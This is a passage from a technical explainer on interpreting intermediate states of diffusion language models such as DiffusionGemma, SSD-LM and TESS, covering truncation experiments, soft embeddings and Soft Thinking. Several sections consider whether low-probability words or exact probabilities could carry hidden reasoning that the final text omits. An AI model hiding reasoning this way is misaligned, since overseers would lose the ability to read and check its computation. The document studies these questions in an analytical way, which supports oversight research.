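The predicted distribution is the better vector to read, but it is a list of 50,265 numbers. Researchers usually shorten it by printing the top word, the top few words, or every word above some probability, by drawing a word at random, or by computing the entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one word has all the probability and $\ln n$ when $n$ words share it equally.

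The table applies these methods to two distributions. The first is the earlier one for "She drank her ___". The second also gives "tea" a probability of 0.654 but divides the rest equally among 346 other words, at 0.001 each.

| Method | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Top word | "tea" | "tea" |
| Top three | "tea", "coffee", "milk" | "tea" and two arbitrary words |
| Probability above 0.03 | "tea", "coffee", "milk" | "tea" |
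| One random draw | "tea" about two times in three, "coffee" one in four | "tea" about two times in three, otherwise any of 346 words |
| Entropy | 0.91 | 2.67 |

The two distributions have the same top word. Their entropies differ clearly, but entropy doesn't identify any words. Printing a fixed number of words works well for the first distribution, but for the second it includes two words that are no more likely than 344 others.

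A probability threshold avoids that problem but leaves the display blank where the model is most uncertain. With a threshold of 0.03, at most 33 words can appear, and if 40 words share the probability equally, each has 0.025 and none appear.

Engels and colleagues compared the top eight words with the 0.03 threshold in DiffusionGemma. They generated answers to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and ran all 48 steps for each block of text. Then they sorted every word that each method selected into one of five categories:

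1. It is the final word at that position.
2. It is a final word up to ten positions away.
3. It resembles the final word at that position, meaning that its embedding is among the 50 nearest to that word's.
4. It resembles a final word up to ten positions away.
5. It is none of these, and they count it as uninterpretable.

With the threshold, more than 85 per cent of the selected words fell into the first four categories, even at the first steps. The top eight included many uninterpretable words, especially late in the process, when a single word usually holds nearly all the probability and the other seven have almost none. Engels and colleagues think these uninterpretable words may be noise, but say they can't rule out that some convey hidden reasoning.

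The categories are broad, but random words would rarely pass, because 21 final words with 50 neighbours each cover at most 1,071 tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary. Common words are a more serious weakness. "The" or a comma will often appear within ten positions, so it counts as interpretable whether or not it reflects a specific guess. Positions where no word exceeds the 0.03 threshold don't contribute to the percentage. The result therefore describes only the words above the threshold, and it comes from a hybrid that may not behave like SSD-LM.

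Temperature also affects these readings. DiffusionGemma divides its logits by a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the process, which sharpens the distribution. With the five logits in the original example (3, 2, 1, −1 and −2), "milk" has a probability of 0.06 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.006 at 0.4. It drops below the threshold although the network's output hasn't changed, so a record of these states should include the temperature or the raw logits.

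### What confidence is worth

*One Block Ahead* (2026), which describes a modified version of DiffusionGemma, reports that DiffusionGemma's own sampler stops early once the average entropy over the block falls below 0.005 and consecutive steps agree on the top words. A block of 256 positions could meet the entropy threshold with one position still evenly split between two words if the other 255 were certain, because the average would be only $\ln 2 / 256 \approx 0.0027$.

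A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded how confident DiffusionGemma was when it committed to each token, and measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The score was 0.749 on GSM8K's mathematics problems (95 per cent confidence interval 0.602 to 0.879) and 0.471 on factual recall (0.383 to 0.544). On their factual questions, then, the answers the model was more confident in were no more likely to be correct.

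In the same study, the model committed to about 13 to 26 tokens of content at once. In some types of text, up to 72 per cent of token pairs settled in the same step. These ties limit how much a reader can infer about the order of the model's reasoning from the order in which words settle.

The word itself seems to be a better guide than its probability to whether it will survive to the final text. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model with a small added network that predicts whether the current top word at a position will be the final one. The network's inputs are compressed embeddings of the top three words, the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, the combined probability of the top three, and the entropy. It was trained on about 20 million recorded generations. The embedding of the top word was by far the most informative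 input.

In SSD-LM's trajectory, "the" fills many positions early on before other words replace it. This may be because a specific word such as "Saturn" is rarely the most probable choice unless the network has evidence for it. If so, a reader should treat early function words as placeholders, even when their probabilities are fairly high.

### What separate positions can't show

All of these methods read one position at a time. Suppose a model has to fill two positions and gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.5 each. Its predicted distributions are then 0.5 each for "New" and "Los" at the first position, and 0.5 each for "York" and "Angeles" at the second. Very different joint distributions over the two positions would produce the same four numbers.

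| Pair | Only real cities | Independent choices | Only mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Los Angeles | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The probabilities of tokens at single positions are called marginal, and those of whole combinations are called joint. With RoBERTa's vocabulary, two positions have about 100,000 marginal probabilities in total and about 2.5 billion joint ones. Printing every marginal probability instead of the top eight wouldn't show which tokens go together, because each one describes only a single position.

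The display doesn't show which words go together because the network doesn't output that information. Its training loss adds up a separate penalty for each position, so it learns to output only marginal probabilities. If the network represents the pairing at all, it does so in internal activations, which disappear at the end of the step. At the next step, it has to work out again that "York" goes with "New". A person can usually infer the pairing for a famous city, but this becomes much harder when two candidate sentences overlap over twenty positions. Engels and colleagues warn that joining the alternatives into coherent sequences may be difficult in practice.

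Drawing words at random doesn't recover the pairing either, because independent draws from the two positions give "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, whichever column of the table is right. Running the network again does help. If someone fixes "New" at the first position and the probability of "York" rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, the network is pairing the words correctly. One can also restart the process many times from the same saved state and count which combinations appear in the finished texts. Engels and colleagues list this kind of resampling among the open problems for DiffusionGemma. Both methods take far more computation than printing a list.

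DiffusionGemma's sampler deals with the same problem through a rule based on entropy. At each step, it sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts as many as it can while

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_j - \max_{j \le k} H_j \le 0.1,$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy at the $j$-th position in that order. It puts random tokens at all the others. The left-hand side is an upper limit on how strongly the accepted tokens can depend on one another, so a small value means that it is nearly safe to choose them separately. "New" and "Los" at even odds have an entropy of 0.69, as do "York" and "Angeles". If only these two positions are undecided, accepting both would make the left-hand side at least 0.69, so the sampler accepts one and leaves the other for a later step. SSD-LM and TESS have no such rule and choose a token at every position in every step, so their intermediate drafts can contain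 mismatched pairs that later steps have to repair.

Some facts about the whole passage do survive in the marginal probabilities. DiffusionGemma fills the unused end of its block with padding tokens, and once padding begins it normally continues to the end. The probability of padding at position $i$ is therefore an estimate of the probability that the answer has ended by then. Engels and colleagues add up the probabilities that each position is not padding to get the expected length:

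$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i^{\text{pad}}).$$

DiffusionGemma was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it gave padding nearly all of the probability at every position beyond 55, and its final answer had 50 tokens. When the requested number of sentences varied, the length estimated from padding after one step closely tracked the final length, even though the model had not yet settled on the words. TESS also learns to produce padding tokens, so the same estimate should be possible there, but the evidence that it works comes from DiffusionGemma.

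### Classifiers and reward models as readers

A person reads a predicted distribution by turning it into words, but another network can take in the whole distribution as a soft embedding. Guidance in SSD-LM and TESS 2 works this way. At each step, a classifier scores the soft embedding, and the sampler adjusts the logits to raise the score. If this steers the text successfully, the unfinished states must contain information that the classifier can use.

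Han and colleagues tested this with an existing sentiment classifier trained on tweets. SSD-LM continued each of 15 short openings, such as "The movie", 20 times with a positive tone and 20 times with a negative one. A second classifier, trained on Yelp reviews, then judged whether the finished text had the intended sentiment.

| Length in tokens | Correct according to the guiding classifier | Correct according to the second classifier | Perplexity |
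|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90.5% | 79.3% | 58.1 |
| 20 | 95.6% | 88.0% | 41.6 |
| 50 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 23.1 |

Mix and Match, the other method in the comparison that could use a ready-made classifier, scored 68.6 per cent at 50 tokens on the second classifier, with a perplexity of 122.3. GeDi scored higher than SSD-LM, at 99.2 per cent, but it needs a specially trained language model and its perplexity was 107.3. The guiding classifier consistently gives higher scores than the second one, possibly because guidance exploits the guiding classifier's weaknesses, or because tweets and reviews express sentiment differently.

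Tae and colleagues replaced the classifier with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The three-point gain on AlpacaEval came at a guidance weight of 0.25. At much higher weights, TESS 2 produced mostly dashes, and the reward model still gave them high scores. A network can therefore score a state highly even when a person could read nothing in it.

These experiments show that a network built for ordinary text can use a soft embedding of a half-finished prediction. They are much weaker evidence that it uses the tail, the many words of low probability. The classifier receives the tail as part of the average, but the top words make up most of that average when they hold most of the probability. Neither paper compares guidance with and without the tail, so the sentiment could come entirely from the likely words.

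The adjustment to the logits also favours words that are already probable. If $R$ is the classifier's score and $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(g_i - \bar g),$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the score rises as the soft embedding moves along token $i$'s embedding, and $\bar g$ is the average of these rates weighted by probability. In the five-word example, "coffee" has a probability of 0.241 and "of" has 0.004. If both words differ equally from the average, "coffee" gets a push 60 times as large. Han and colleagues multiply the adjustment by as much as 2,000, so a strong enough preference could still lift an unlikely word to the top. Telling whether the tail contributes anything would take a run in which the classifier received only the top words.

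## How much is lost when only the top words are passed on?

For each position in its text, DiffusionGemma predicts 262,144 probabilities, of which a person can read perhaps ten. If the model performs just as well without the others, a short list of words may be all a reader needs. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some took models that discard much of each prediction and fed the prediction back in. Engels and colleagues took DiffusionGemma, which already passes on a summary of every distribution, and limited that summary to a few words. Only one of these experiments, on TESS, uses simplex diffusion proper, and the rest use masked models or the hybrid.

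### Adding the previous prediction to TESS

TESS gives its network the average of the noisy state and the previous prediction. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared this with a version without self-conditioning and with the original form of self-conditioning, which concatenates the two vectors.

| Task and measure | No self-conditioning | Original form | TESS's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences (SARI) | 44.1 | 52.2 | 54.2 |
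| Simplifying sentences (BLEU) | 30.8 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
| Simplifying sentences (ROUGE-L) | 52.6 | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| Paraphrasing questions (BLEU) | 25.9 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Paraphrasing questions (ROUGE-L) | 59.7 | 61.7 | 61.2 |

Feeding the prediction back raised all five scores, much more for simplification than for paraphrasing. The choice between the two forms mattered less, and averaging did better on three of the five measures.

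No version of the experiment is known to feed back only the top word, so the gains could still come entirely from giving the network a clean copy of its first choice.

### Feeding guesses back into masked models

Masked models such as Dream discard more than TESS does. At each step, the network predicts a distribution for every masked position, but the sampler fills in only some of them. It returns the others to the network as plain masks and discards their predictions.

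Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the plain mask with a blend of the mask and the network's best guesses:

$$\text{input} = (1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} \pi_i\, e_i.$$

Here $m$ is the embedding of the mask, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the token's probability, rescaled so that the top $k$ add up to 1. With $k = 3$, the prediction for "She drank her ___" becomes 0.665 for "tea", 0.245 for "coffee" and 0.090 for "milk", while "rain" and "of" drop out. The weight $\lambda$ rises as the entropy of the prediction falls, so a more confident prediction replaces more of the mask embedding.

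They first trained a model with 169 million parameters on OpenWebText, using the top three words. With one denoising step per token, it scored 0.602 on MAUVE, where 1 is perfect, while the same model with plain masks scored 0.034. Its text had a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 50.5 for the plain-mask model. Soft masking needs two passes of the network for each training update, but a version trained with half as many updates did almost as well, with a MAUVE score of 0.596 and a perplexity of 24.6.

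The network made these large gains with three words per position. Hersche and colleagues also tried passing on the whole distribution, with a temperature that the model learned in training. On OpenWebText this worked about as well as passing on the top three words, but it took more computation and memory. On larger models it brought no improvement. However, a learned temperature can itself shrink the tail, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with the tail at its original weight.

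For programming tasks, the best setting was $k = 1$. Hersche and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Dream and Dream-Coder, to receive only the top word at each masked position. HumanEval and MBPP measure the percentage of programming problems a model solves. Each cell of the table gives the score with plain masks, then the score with soft masks, after the same amount of fine-tuning.

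| Model and test | One step per four tokens | One step per two tokens | One step per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 28.5 → 29.5 | 53.8 → 57.2 | 75.7 → 76.2 |
| Dream-Coder, MBPP | 25.9 → 33.2 | 49.8 → 56.2 | 65.6 → 67.0 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 19.0 → 24.8 | 33.0 → 38.3 | 59.5 → 57.8 |
| Dream, MBPP | 27.0 → 32.3 | 43.1 → 48.4 | 58.3 → 56.4 |

Passing on one provisional word helps most when the model has few steps, and at one step per token it slightly lowered Dream's score. The biggest gain that Hersche and colleagues report is 15.1 points, for Dream on an extended version of MBPP. Part of that gain is an artefact of comparing against a model fine-tuned with plain masks, which had lowered its score from 45.8 to 39.6. The improvement over the original model is 8.9 points.

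Even with $k = 1$, the tail indirectly affects the network's input, because the weight $\lambda$ depends on the entropy of the whole distribution. The network receives one word and one number that reflects how widely the remaining probability was spread.

In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) kept the top three words and changed only how the model blends them. They found that token embeddings in a masked model all have roughly the same length, and that the mask's embedding is about 73 degrees from the average embedding of the predicted words. The straight-line average of two equally long vectors at that angle is about 20 per cent shorter than either. They therefore blended the vectors along an arc instead of a straight line, and gave the result the same length as the mask's embedding.

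After 7,000 further training steps, their model generated 1,024 tokens in 64 steps with a perplexity of 72.5, compared with 82.6 for the straight-line average and 87.3 for plain masks. It also scored 28 to 56 per cent higher on MAUVE than the straight-line average, but both scored very low. The straight-line average scored about 0.009 with 64 steps.

Nigam and colleagues attribute the improvement to geometry, but this is uncertain because their model with straight-line averaging learned a weight of only about 0.03 for the predicted words. At that weight, the blend is about 2 per cent shorter than the mask's embedding. Still, their result complicates any experiment that alters a soft embedding. Performance can change because the new vector has a length or direction unfamiliar to the network, even if it represents the same words.

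### How DiffusionGemma carries its predictions

DiffusionGemma is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers call each block of 256 tokens a canvas. Engels and colleagues describe the procedure for one canvas:

1. The network processes the prompt once and stores the results. The sampler fills the canvas with random tokens and sets the soft embedding at every position to zero.
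2. A small extra network transforms each soft embedding, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the current token. The main network then processes the whole canvas together and outputs logits for every position.
3. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature and applies softmax. It uses the resulting distribution twice, to draw a candidate token and to compute the soft embedding for the next step.
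4. The sampler keeps the candidates at the positions with the lowest entropy and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

The model repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 48 times but usually stops after about 12, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The most probable token at each position becomes the text. The finished canvas joins the prompt, and the next canvas starts from random tokens with no soft embeddings, so only text passes from one canvas to the next.

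According to Google's documentation, the fourth step refines the canvas using only tokens that the model is relatively certain about. The entropy limit of 0.1 is strict, because it requires every accepted token except one to come from a distribution whose top word has a probability of at least 0.98.

At an uncertain position such as "She drank her ___", the sampler will usually replace the network's top word, "tea", with a random token. The soft embedding is then the only input at that position that carries the network's earlier estimate, so truncating it is a severe test.

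The temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4, makes the test easier by shifting probability from unlikely words to likely ones. The table shows the effect on a prediction that gives "tea" a probability of 0.654 and divides the rest equally among 346 other words, assuming that the temperature falls evenly over all 48 steps.

| Point in the process | Temperature | "Tea" | The other 346 words together |
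|---|---|---|---|
| Before any scaling | 1 | 0.654 | 0.346 |
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Step 12 | 0.71 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| Step 48 | 0.4 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

By step 48, the sampler has already removed nearly all of this tail before any truncation. A canvas that finishes in 12 steps keeps more, but still only a tenth of what the network predicted.

These features limit the comparison with simplex diffusion, where Gaussian noise is added to the vocabulary vector itself instead of replacing tokens. TESS builds its next state from the top word at every position, even when the prediction is uncertain, so that word reaches the next step without the self-conditioning path. TESS's averaging formula also has no temperature, so if TESS feeds back raw predictions, more of the tail reaches its network than reaches DiffusionGemma's.

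### Cutting the distribution down

Engels and colleagues truncated the distribution behind the soft embedding at every position and every step, keeping either the top $k$ tokens or every token whose probability was at least $p$. The kept tokens retain their exact probabilities, and the other tokens share the remaining probability equally. With $k = 2$, the five-word prediction changes as follows.

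| Token | Original | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| coffee | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| milk | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| rain | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| of | 0.004 | 0.035 |

The truncated soft embedding is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} p_i\, e_i + r\,\bar e,$$

where $r$ is the remaining probability and $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the other tokens. In a vocabulary of 262,144, removing eight tokens from that average hardly changes it, so $\bar e$ is practically the same vector everywhere. The network can no longer tell whether "milk" was more likely than "rain". The candidate tokens still come from the original distribution, because the truncation affects only the soft embedding.

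In their online summary, Engels, McDougall and colleagues label the threshold method "top p", which is easy to confuse with the top-*p* selection in SSD-LM. They explain in a reply there that $p$ is a cutoff for each token's probability. A larger $p$ therefore keeps fewer tokens, whereas in SSD-LM it keeps more.

Engels and colleagues tested the truncated model on two sets of programming problems (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It performed as well as the original when they kept the top eight tokens, and also when they used a threshold of 0.03. Performance tended to fall when they kept fewer tokens.

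The threshold result is more informative about the tail because, late in the process, the threshold method usually passes on only the top word, while the top-eight method still passes on seven unlikely words in order. Where no word reaches the threshold, the network receives just $\bar e$. Neither loss made the model's scores worse.

### Which words survive the cut

A truncated state is useful to a reader only if the remaining words make sense. In the WildChat test, Engels and colleagues found that most words above the threshold matched or resembled nearby words in the final text, but many of the top eight did not.

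The chart's caption gives the threshold as 0.3, but the text consistently gives 0.03, the value used in the benchmark tests, so the caption is probably a misprint. The difference matters because at most three words at a position can exceed 0.3, and guesses that confident would be much more likely to appear in the final text.

The benchmark results make it less likely that the unmatched words among the top eight carry hidden reasoning, at least in the late steps. Most of the unmatched words in those steps have tiny probabilities, so the 0.03 threshold removes them, and the model performs just as well without them. But the two experiments used different prompts, so this argument assumes that the model treats such words similarly in benchmark problems and ordinary conversations.

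It doesn't apply to the words above the threshold that match nothing in the final text. The online summary puts these at about 10 per cent early in generation. Engels and colleagues suggest that some may be guesses for a different version of the sentence, or intermediate results in the model's reasoning. They list confident words like these as a subject for further work.

### Down to one word

According to a later replication, most of the drop in performance at small $k$ comes from the sampler. With only a few words left in the soft embedding, the model often began to repeat a single token and never reached an answer. The drop therefore may not mean that the second and third words carry something the model needs.

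The replication then used a gentler sampler, with three changes from the standard settings.

| Setting | Standard | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy bound | 0.1 | 0.02 |

All three changes helped, and together they largely prevented the repetition. The model then kept most of its performance with only the top word in each soft embedding. The replication found rare tasks in which the second word affects the answer, but on the benchmarks even that word seems mostly dispensable.

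The lower entropy bound makes the sampler accept tokens more slowly. All but one of the accepted tokens must now come from a distribution whose top word has a probability of about 0.997, up from 0.98. So a wrong first guess is less likely to enter the canvas while the model is still uncertain.

Running 96 steps instead of 48 also gives the network more chances to predict dropped words again. If the model drops "coffee" from the soft embedding at one step, the prompt and the rest of the canvas may still be enough for the network to predict it at the next. The recovery shows that the model can manage without the dropped words when it has more steps, but it doesn't show that they were useless at 48 steps.

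### Does the same score mean that nothing was lost?

The truncated state contains eight tokens and their probabilities. Choosing the tokens from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary takes up to 129 bits, and storing their probabilities at 16 bits each takes another 128. That makes 257 bits per position, far below the 45,056 bits that the full soft embedding could hold, but 14 times as much as a single token holds.

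About half of that capacity is in the probabilities, which a plain list of words omits. The network receives a slightly different input if "tea" has a probability of 0.654 instead of 0.651, and a model could in principle use such differences to carry information. Engels and colleagues left the probabilities of the words they kept unchanged. Rounding them to a few levels, such as "likely" and "possible", would test whether the model needs the exact values.

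Truncation also gives the network inputs unlike those in its training, because it spreads probability evenly over all the unlikely tokens. Engels and colleagues point out that the experiment may therefore overestimate the harm. They suggest setting those tokens' probabilities to zero instead, or using word frequencies from ordinary text. This problem makes the losses at small $k$ hard to interpret, but it doesn't weaken the result at $k = 8$, where the model still worked despite the unusual input.

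A more serious limitation is that the benchmarks may not require the soft embedding to carry much information. Engels and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before answering, so it could store intermediate results as text in one canvas and use them in the next, even though the soft embedding doesn't carry over. A harder test would use a problem that needs several steps of reasoning, and limit the model to a single canvas and an answer too short to show those steps.

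The benchmark scores are also averages. If a model solves 70 per cent of 200 problems, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the average could easily hide failures on a few problems that depend on the tail. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

There is no equivalent experiment yet for simplex diffusion proper. SSD-LM already passes on only one token per position, so there is nothing to truncate, and SSD-2's weights aren't public. Researchers could apply the same truncation to TESS 2 if it turns out to feed back raw predictions.

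## Can a model compute with words that are not its first choice?

With a gentler sampler, DiffusionGemma keeps most of its benchmark performance when each soft embedding carries only the network's top word. The other words could still matter on particular problems. A second choice might stay in the distribution until later evidence favours it, or the network might work out results for several candidates in the same step. In the second case, the model would be reasoning with words that may never rank first or appear in the text.

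The most direct tests of this in a diffusion model used DiffusionGemma, the hybrid. Their results don't carry over to SSD-LM with its usual sampling, which discards the model's second choices. They could apply to SSD-2, and to TESS and TESS 2 if those models feed back raw predictions.

### One operation on several words

A soft embedding is a weighted sum of token embeddings. An operation $A$ is linear if applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding up the results. Suppose a network has to move a letter three places along the alphabet, and gives G a probability of 0.6 and H 0.4. Then

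$$A(0.6\,e_G + 0.4\,e_H) = 0.6\,Ae_G + 0.4\,Ae_H = 0.6\,e_J + 0.4\,e_K,$$

provided that $A$ turns each letter's embedding into that of the letter three places later. One application of $A$ produces both answers, and each answer keeps the weight of the letter it came from.

For example, the network could arrange the 26 letters around a circle, with A at angle zero, and rotate the circle by 3/26 of a turn.

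| Input | Before the rotation | After the rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | (0.12, 0.99) | (−0.57, 0.82) | J |
| H | (−0.12, 0.99) | (−0.75, 0.66) | K |
| 0.6 G + 0.4 H | (0.02, 0.99) | (−0.64, 0.76) | 0.6 J + 0.4 K |

Two dimensions are too few to keep the letters separate in a mixture, since an even mixture of G and I points in the same direction as H. With 26 dimensions, each letter could have its own axis. Any rule that replaces one letter with another would then be linear, including tripling the letter's position in the alphabet, which is not linear on the circle. Whether a network can process a mixture therefore depends on both the task and how the network represents the letters.

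Real networks also contain many non-linear operations, so the algebra shows only that parallel computation is possible.

### Changing DiffusionGemma's second choice

The researchers who replicated the truncation experiment also asked DiffusionGemma to pick any capital letter from A to W, write it, and then write the letter three places later. The model consistently wrote G and J, although its distribution for the first letter included other options.

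They then stopped the process at an intermediate step, added probability to another letter at the first position, always keeping G the most probable, and measured how the distribution at the answer position changed, averaged over random seeds. In the case they describe in full, they added probability to H, and one step later the top answer had changed from J to K. Adding probability to other letters mostly raised the probability of the letter three places later in the alphabet. Someone reading only the top words would have seen the answer change to K while the first position still showed G, with no visible reason for the change.

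Next, the researchers added several letters at once. They counted a set as a success only if every added letter's answer rose by more than the average for the other possible answers. If each answer were equally likely to fall above or below that average, a set of three letters would succeed by chance one time in eight. DiffusionGemma succeeded more often than chance.

The effect disappeared when the task was to multiply the letter's position by three or take an absolute value, and the researchers couldn't easily find other tasks that showed it. They suggest a shift is easy because it is a simple linear operation, such as a rotation. The failure on multiplication fits this explanation, since tripling is not linear on a circle.

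The experiment is good evidence that a second choice can affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model processes several choices in parallel. The researchers supplied the extra letters themselves, so it doesn't show that the model uses its own second choices this way. The average over seeds could also combine runs that each followed a different letter. It would be more convincing if all the matching answers were raised within a single run.

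### A second answer that takes over

The researchers also looked for a task in which a second choice matters without any added probability. They found one in writing a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are in the same order backwards. The canvas held "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" for the first few steps, then changed to "All for one and one for all" and stayed there.

In the distributions, the idiom starts with almost no probability where the two phrases differ, then gains steadily as the first phrase loses probability. When the researchers removed the idiom's words from the distribution after a certain step, the switch didn't happen. This suggests that the switch depended on the probability the idiom had already gained. The strongest version of the test would remove the words only from the soft embedding, because if the sampler couldn't draw them either, the idiom could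 never replace the first phrase.

The first phrase isn't a palindrome, since backwards it reads "all fall leaves when fall leaves all", so the switch corrected a mistake. But the switch doesn't require parallel computation, because the network could have raised the idiom's probability a little at each step and used the distribution to record its progress.

### One word in several places

Engels and colleagues describe two related patterns in DiffusionGemma, which they call token smearing and sequence smearing. In token smearing, a word is likely to appear but its position is not yet fixed, so the network spreads the word's probability over neighbouring positions. When they asked for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" was almost certain to appear in the function's description, and the network gave it probability across much of that description before fixing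 its positions. The probability of newlines was spread even more widely.

No smearing appeared when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before. The model couldn't predict more than one number ahead, so it had no later numbers to spread.

Sequence smearing mixes two versions of a longer passage. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 3, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, which was most often 12. The extra digit moves every later word one place to the right, as in this invented example.

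| Version | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 9 | square | numbers | lie |
| Two digits | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |

If each version has half the probability, "square" has 0.5 at both the second and third positions. A list of the top word at each position could then read "9 square square numbers", which matches neither version.

By step 4, the model had settled on a one-digit answer and the later words had moved into place, although one figure caption says this change finished at step 6. The answer was 9 at first, but over the next three steps the model worked out the square roots of the endpoints and corrected it to 8, which is right if 400 itself doesn't count. Engels and colleagues also saw the model get stuck on wrong answers, often when a correction would have moved the rest of the text.

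Engels and colleagues compare sequence smearing to beam search, a method that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the best. But in this example, the two versions differ mainly in spacing. They suspect that DiffusionGemma can also hold two full sentences with quite different meanings at once, but they found no convincing case. The palindrome may be one, since the idiom and the phrase about leaves both appear in the distribution for several steps.

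### A number that the final text leaves out

In another of their tests, the important word is the top choice only temporarily. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like Fibonacci's, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. Starting from 1 and 2, the sequence would be 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34. The model needs the hidden 3 to calculate 5 and the hidden 13 to calculate 21.

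DiffusionGemma often solved this by writing the 3 first, then replacing it with "Gold" once the later numbers had settled, so the final text omits a digit that the calculation used. In other runs, "Gold" ranked only second or third, and the 3 stayed. Engels and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger autoregressive model from Google, can't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

This method doesn't need a soft embedding, because the 3 can pass between steps as an ordinary token. SSD-LM could in principle do the same within a block. A reader would find the 3 in a log of top words, but not in the finished text.

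| Case | Finished text | Top word at every step | Several words with their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | The final pair of letters | An unexplained change from J to K | H in second place before the change |
| Palindrome | The idiom | A sudden change of phrase | The idiom's gradual rise |
| Square numbers | The answer 8 | A jumbled draft, then 9, then 8 | One-digit and two-digit answers side by side |
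| Fibonacci | "Gold" | 3, then "Gold" | "Gold" waiting below the 3 |

A full record of the trajectory recovers the relevant words in all four cases, though not always which of them belong together.

### Feeding mixtures to autoregressive models

Researchers can also feed soft embeddings to an ordinary autoregressive model and compare the result with feeding it single words. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) did this without further training. While the model reasons, it receives a soft embedding of its likely next words instead of one chosen word, and it returns to ordinary words for the answer.

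Zhang and colleagues argue that this lets the model follow many lines of reasoning at once. The exact probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over every possible next word $t$, which they replace with a single run on the average word:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)\;\approx\; p\Big(y\;\Big|\;x,\ \sum_t p(t\mid x)\,t\Big).$$

The two sides would be equal if the network's output were linear in that input, so the argument assumes the property in doubt.

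They report that the average score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 83.84 to 86.32 per cent on four tests, while the model generated 11.6 per cent less text. About two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same code but found no such gain. They averaged over 32 runs on the smaller competitions. On AIME 2024, they measured 76.67 per cent for Soft Thinking, while Zhang and colleagues reported 83.33. The table shows Wu, Lu and colleagues' averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

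| Model | Most probable word | Sampled word | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Three of these averages don't match the individual scores, which give 71.50 for DeepSeek with Soft Thinking, and 83.63 and 84.62 for QwQ and Skywork with noise. With the corrected averages, Soft Thinking still does worse than sampling, and adding noise still makes it slightly better.

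To find out why, Wu and colleagues recorded nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. They compared the model's next prediction after the full mixture with its predictions after the top word alone and after the second word alone. The mixture and the top word usually led to almost the same prediction. The second word often led to a prediction about as different from the mixture's as the measure allowed.

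They also built mixtures with 0.6 of one word and 0.4 of another, choosing words that led to different continuations. They applied the logit lens, which turns a network's internal activations into words by treating each layer as if it were the last. For the first two or three layers, words associated with both inputs became more prominent. In later layers, words associated with the 0.6 input dominated.

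The Gumbel noise changes which word has the most weight in the mixture. It adds a random amount to each word's log-probability before another softmax, so each word gets the most weight about as often as its original probability implies. The noise helps, which suggests that Soft Thinking suffers from following the most probable word too consistently. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) similarly adds noise to soft embeddings so that the model tries different lines of reasoning, which reinforcement learning requires.

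*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) points out that the mixtures in Soft Thinking are barely mixtures. For QwQ-32B, their average entropy was 0.18, the same as a split of about 96 to 4 between two words. When several words did share the probability, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, and a choice between "(" and "{" doesn't represent two lines of reasoning.

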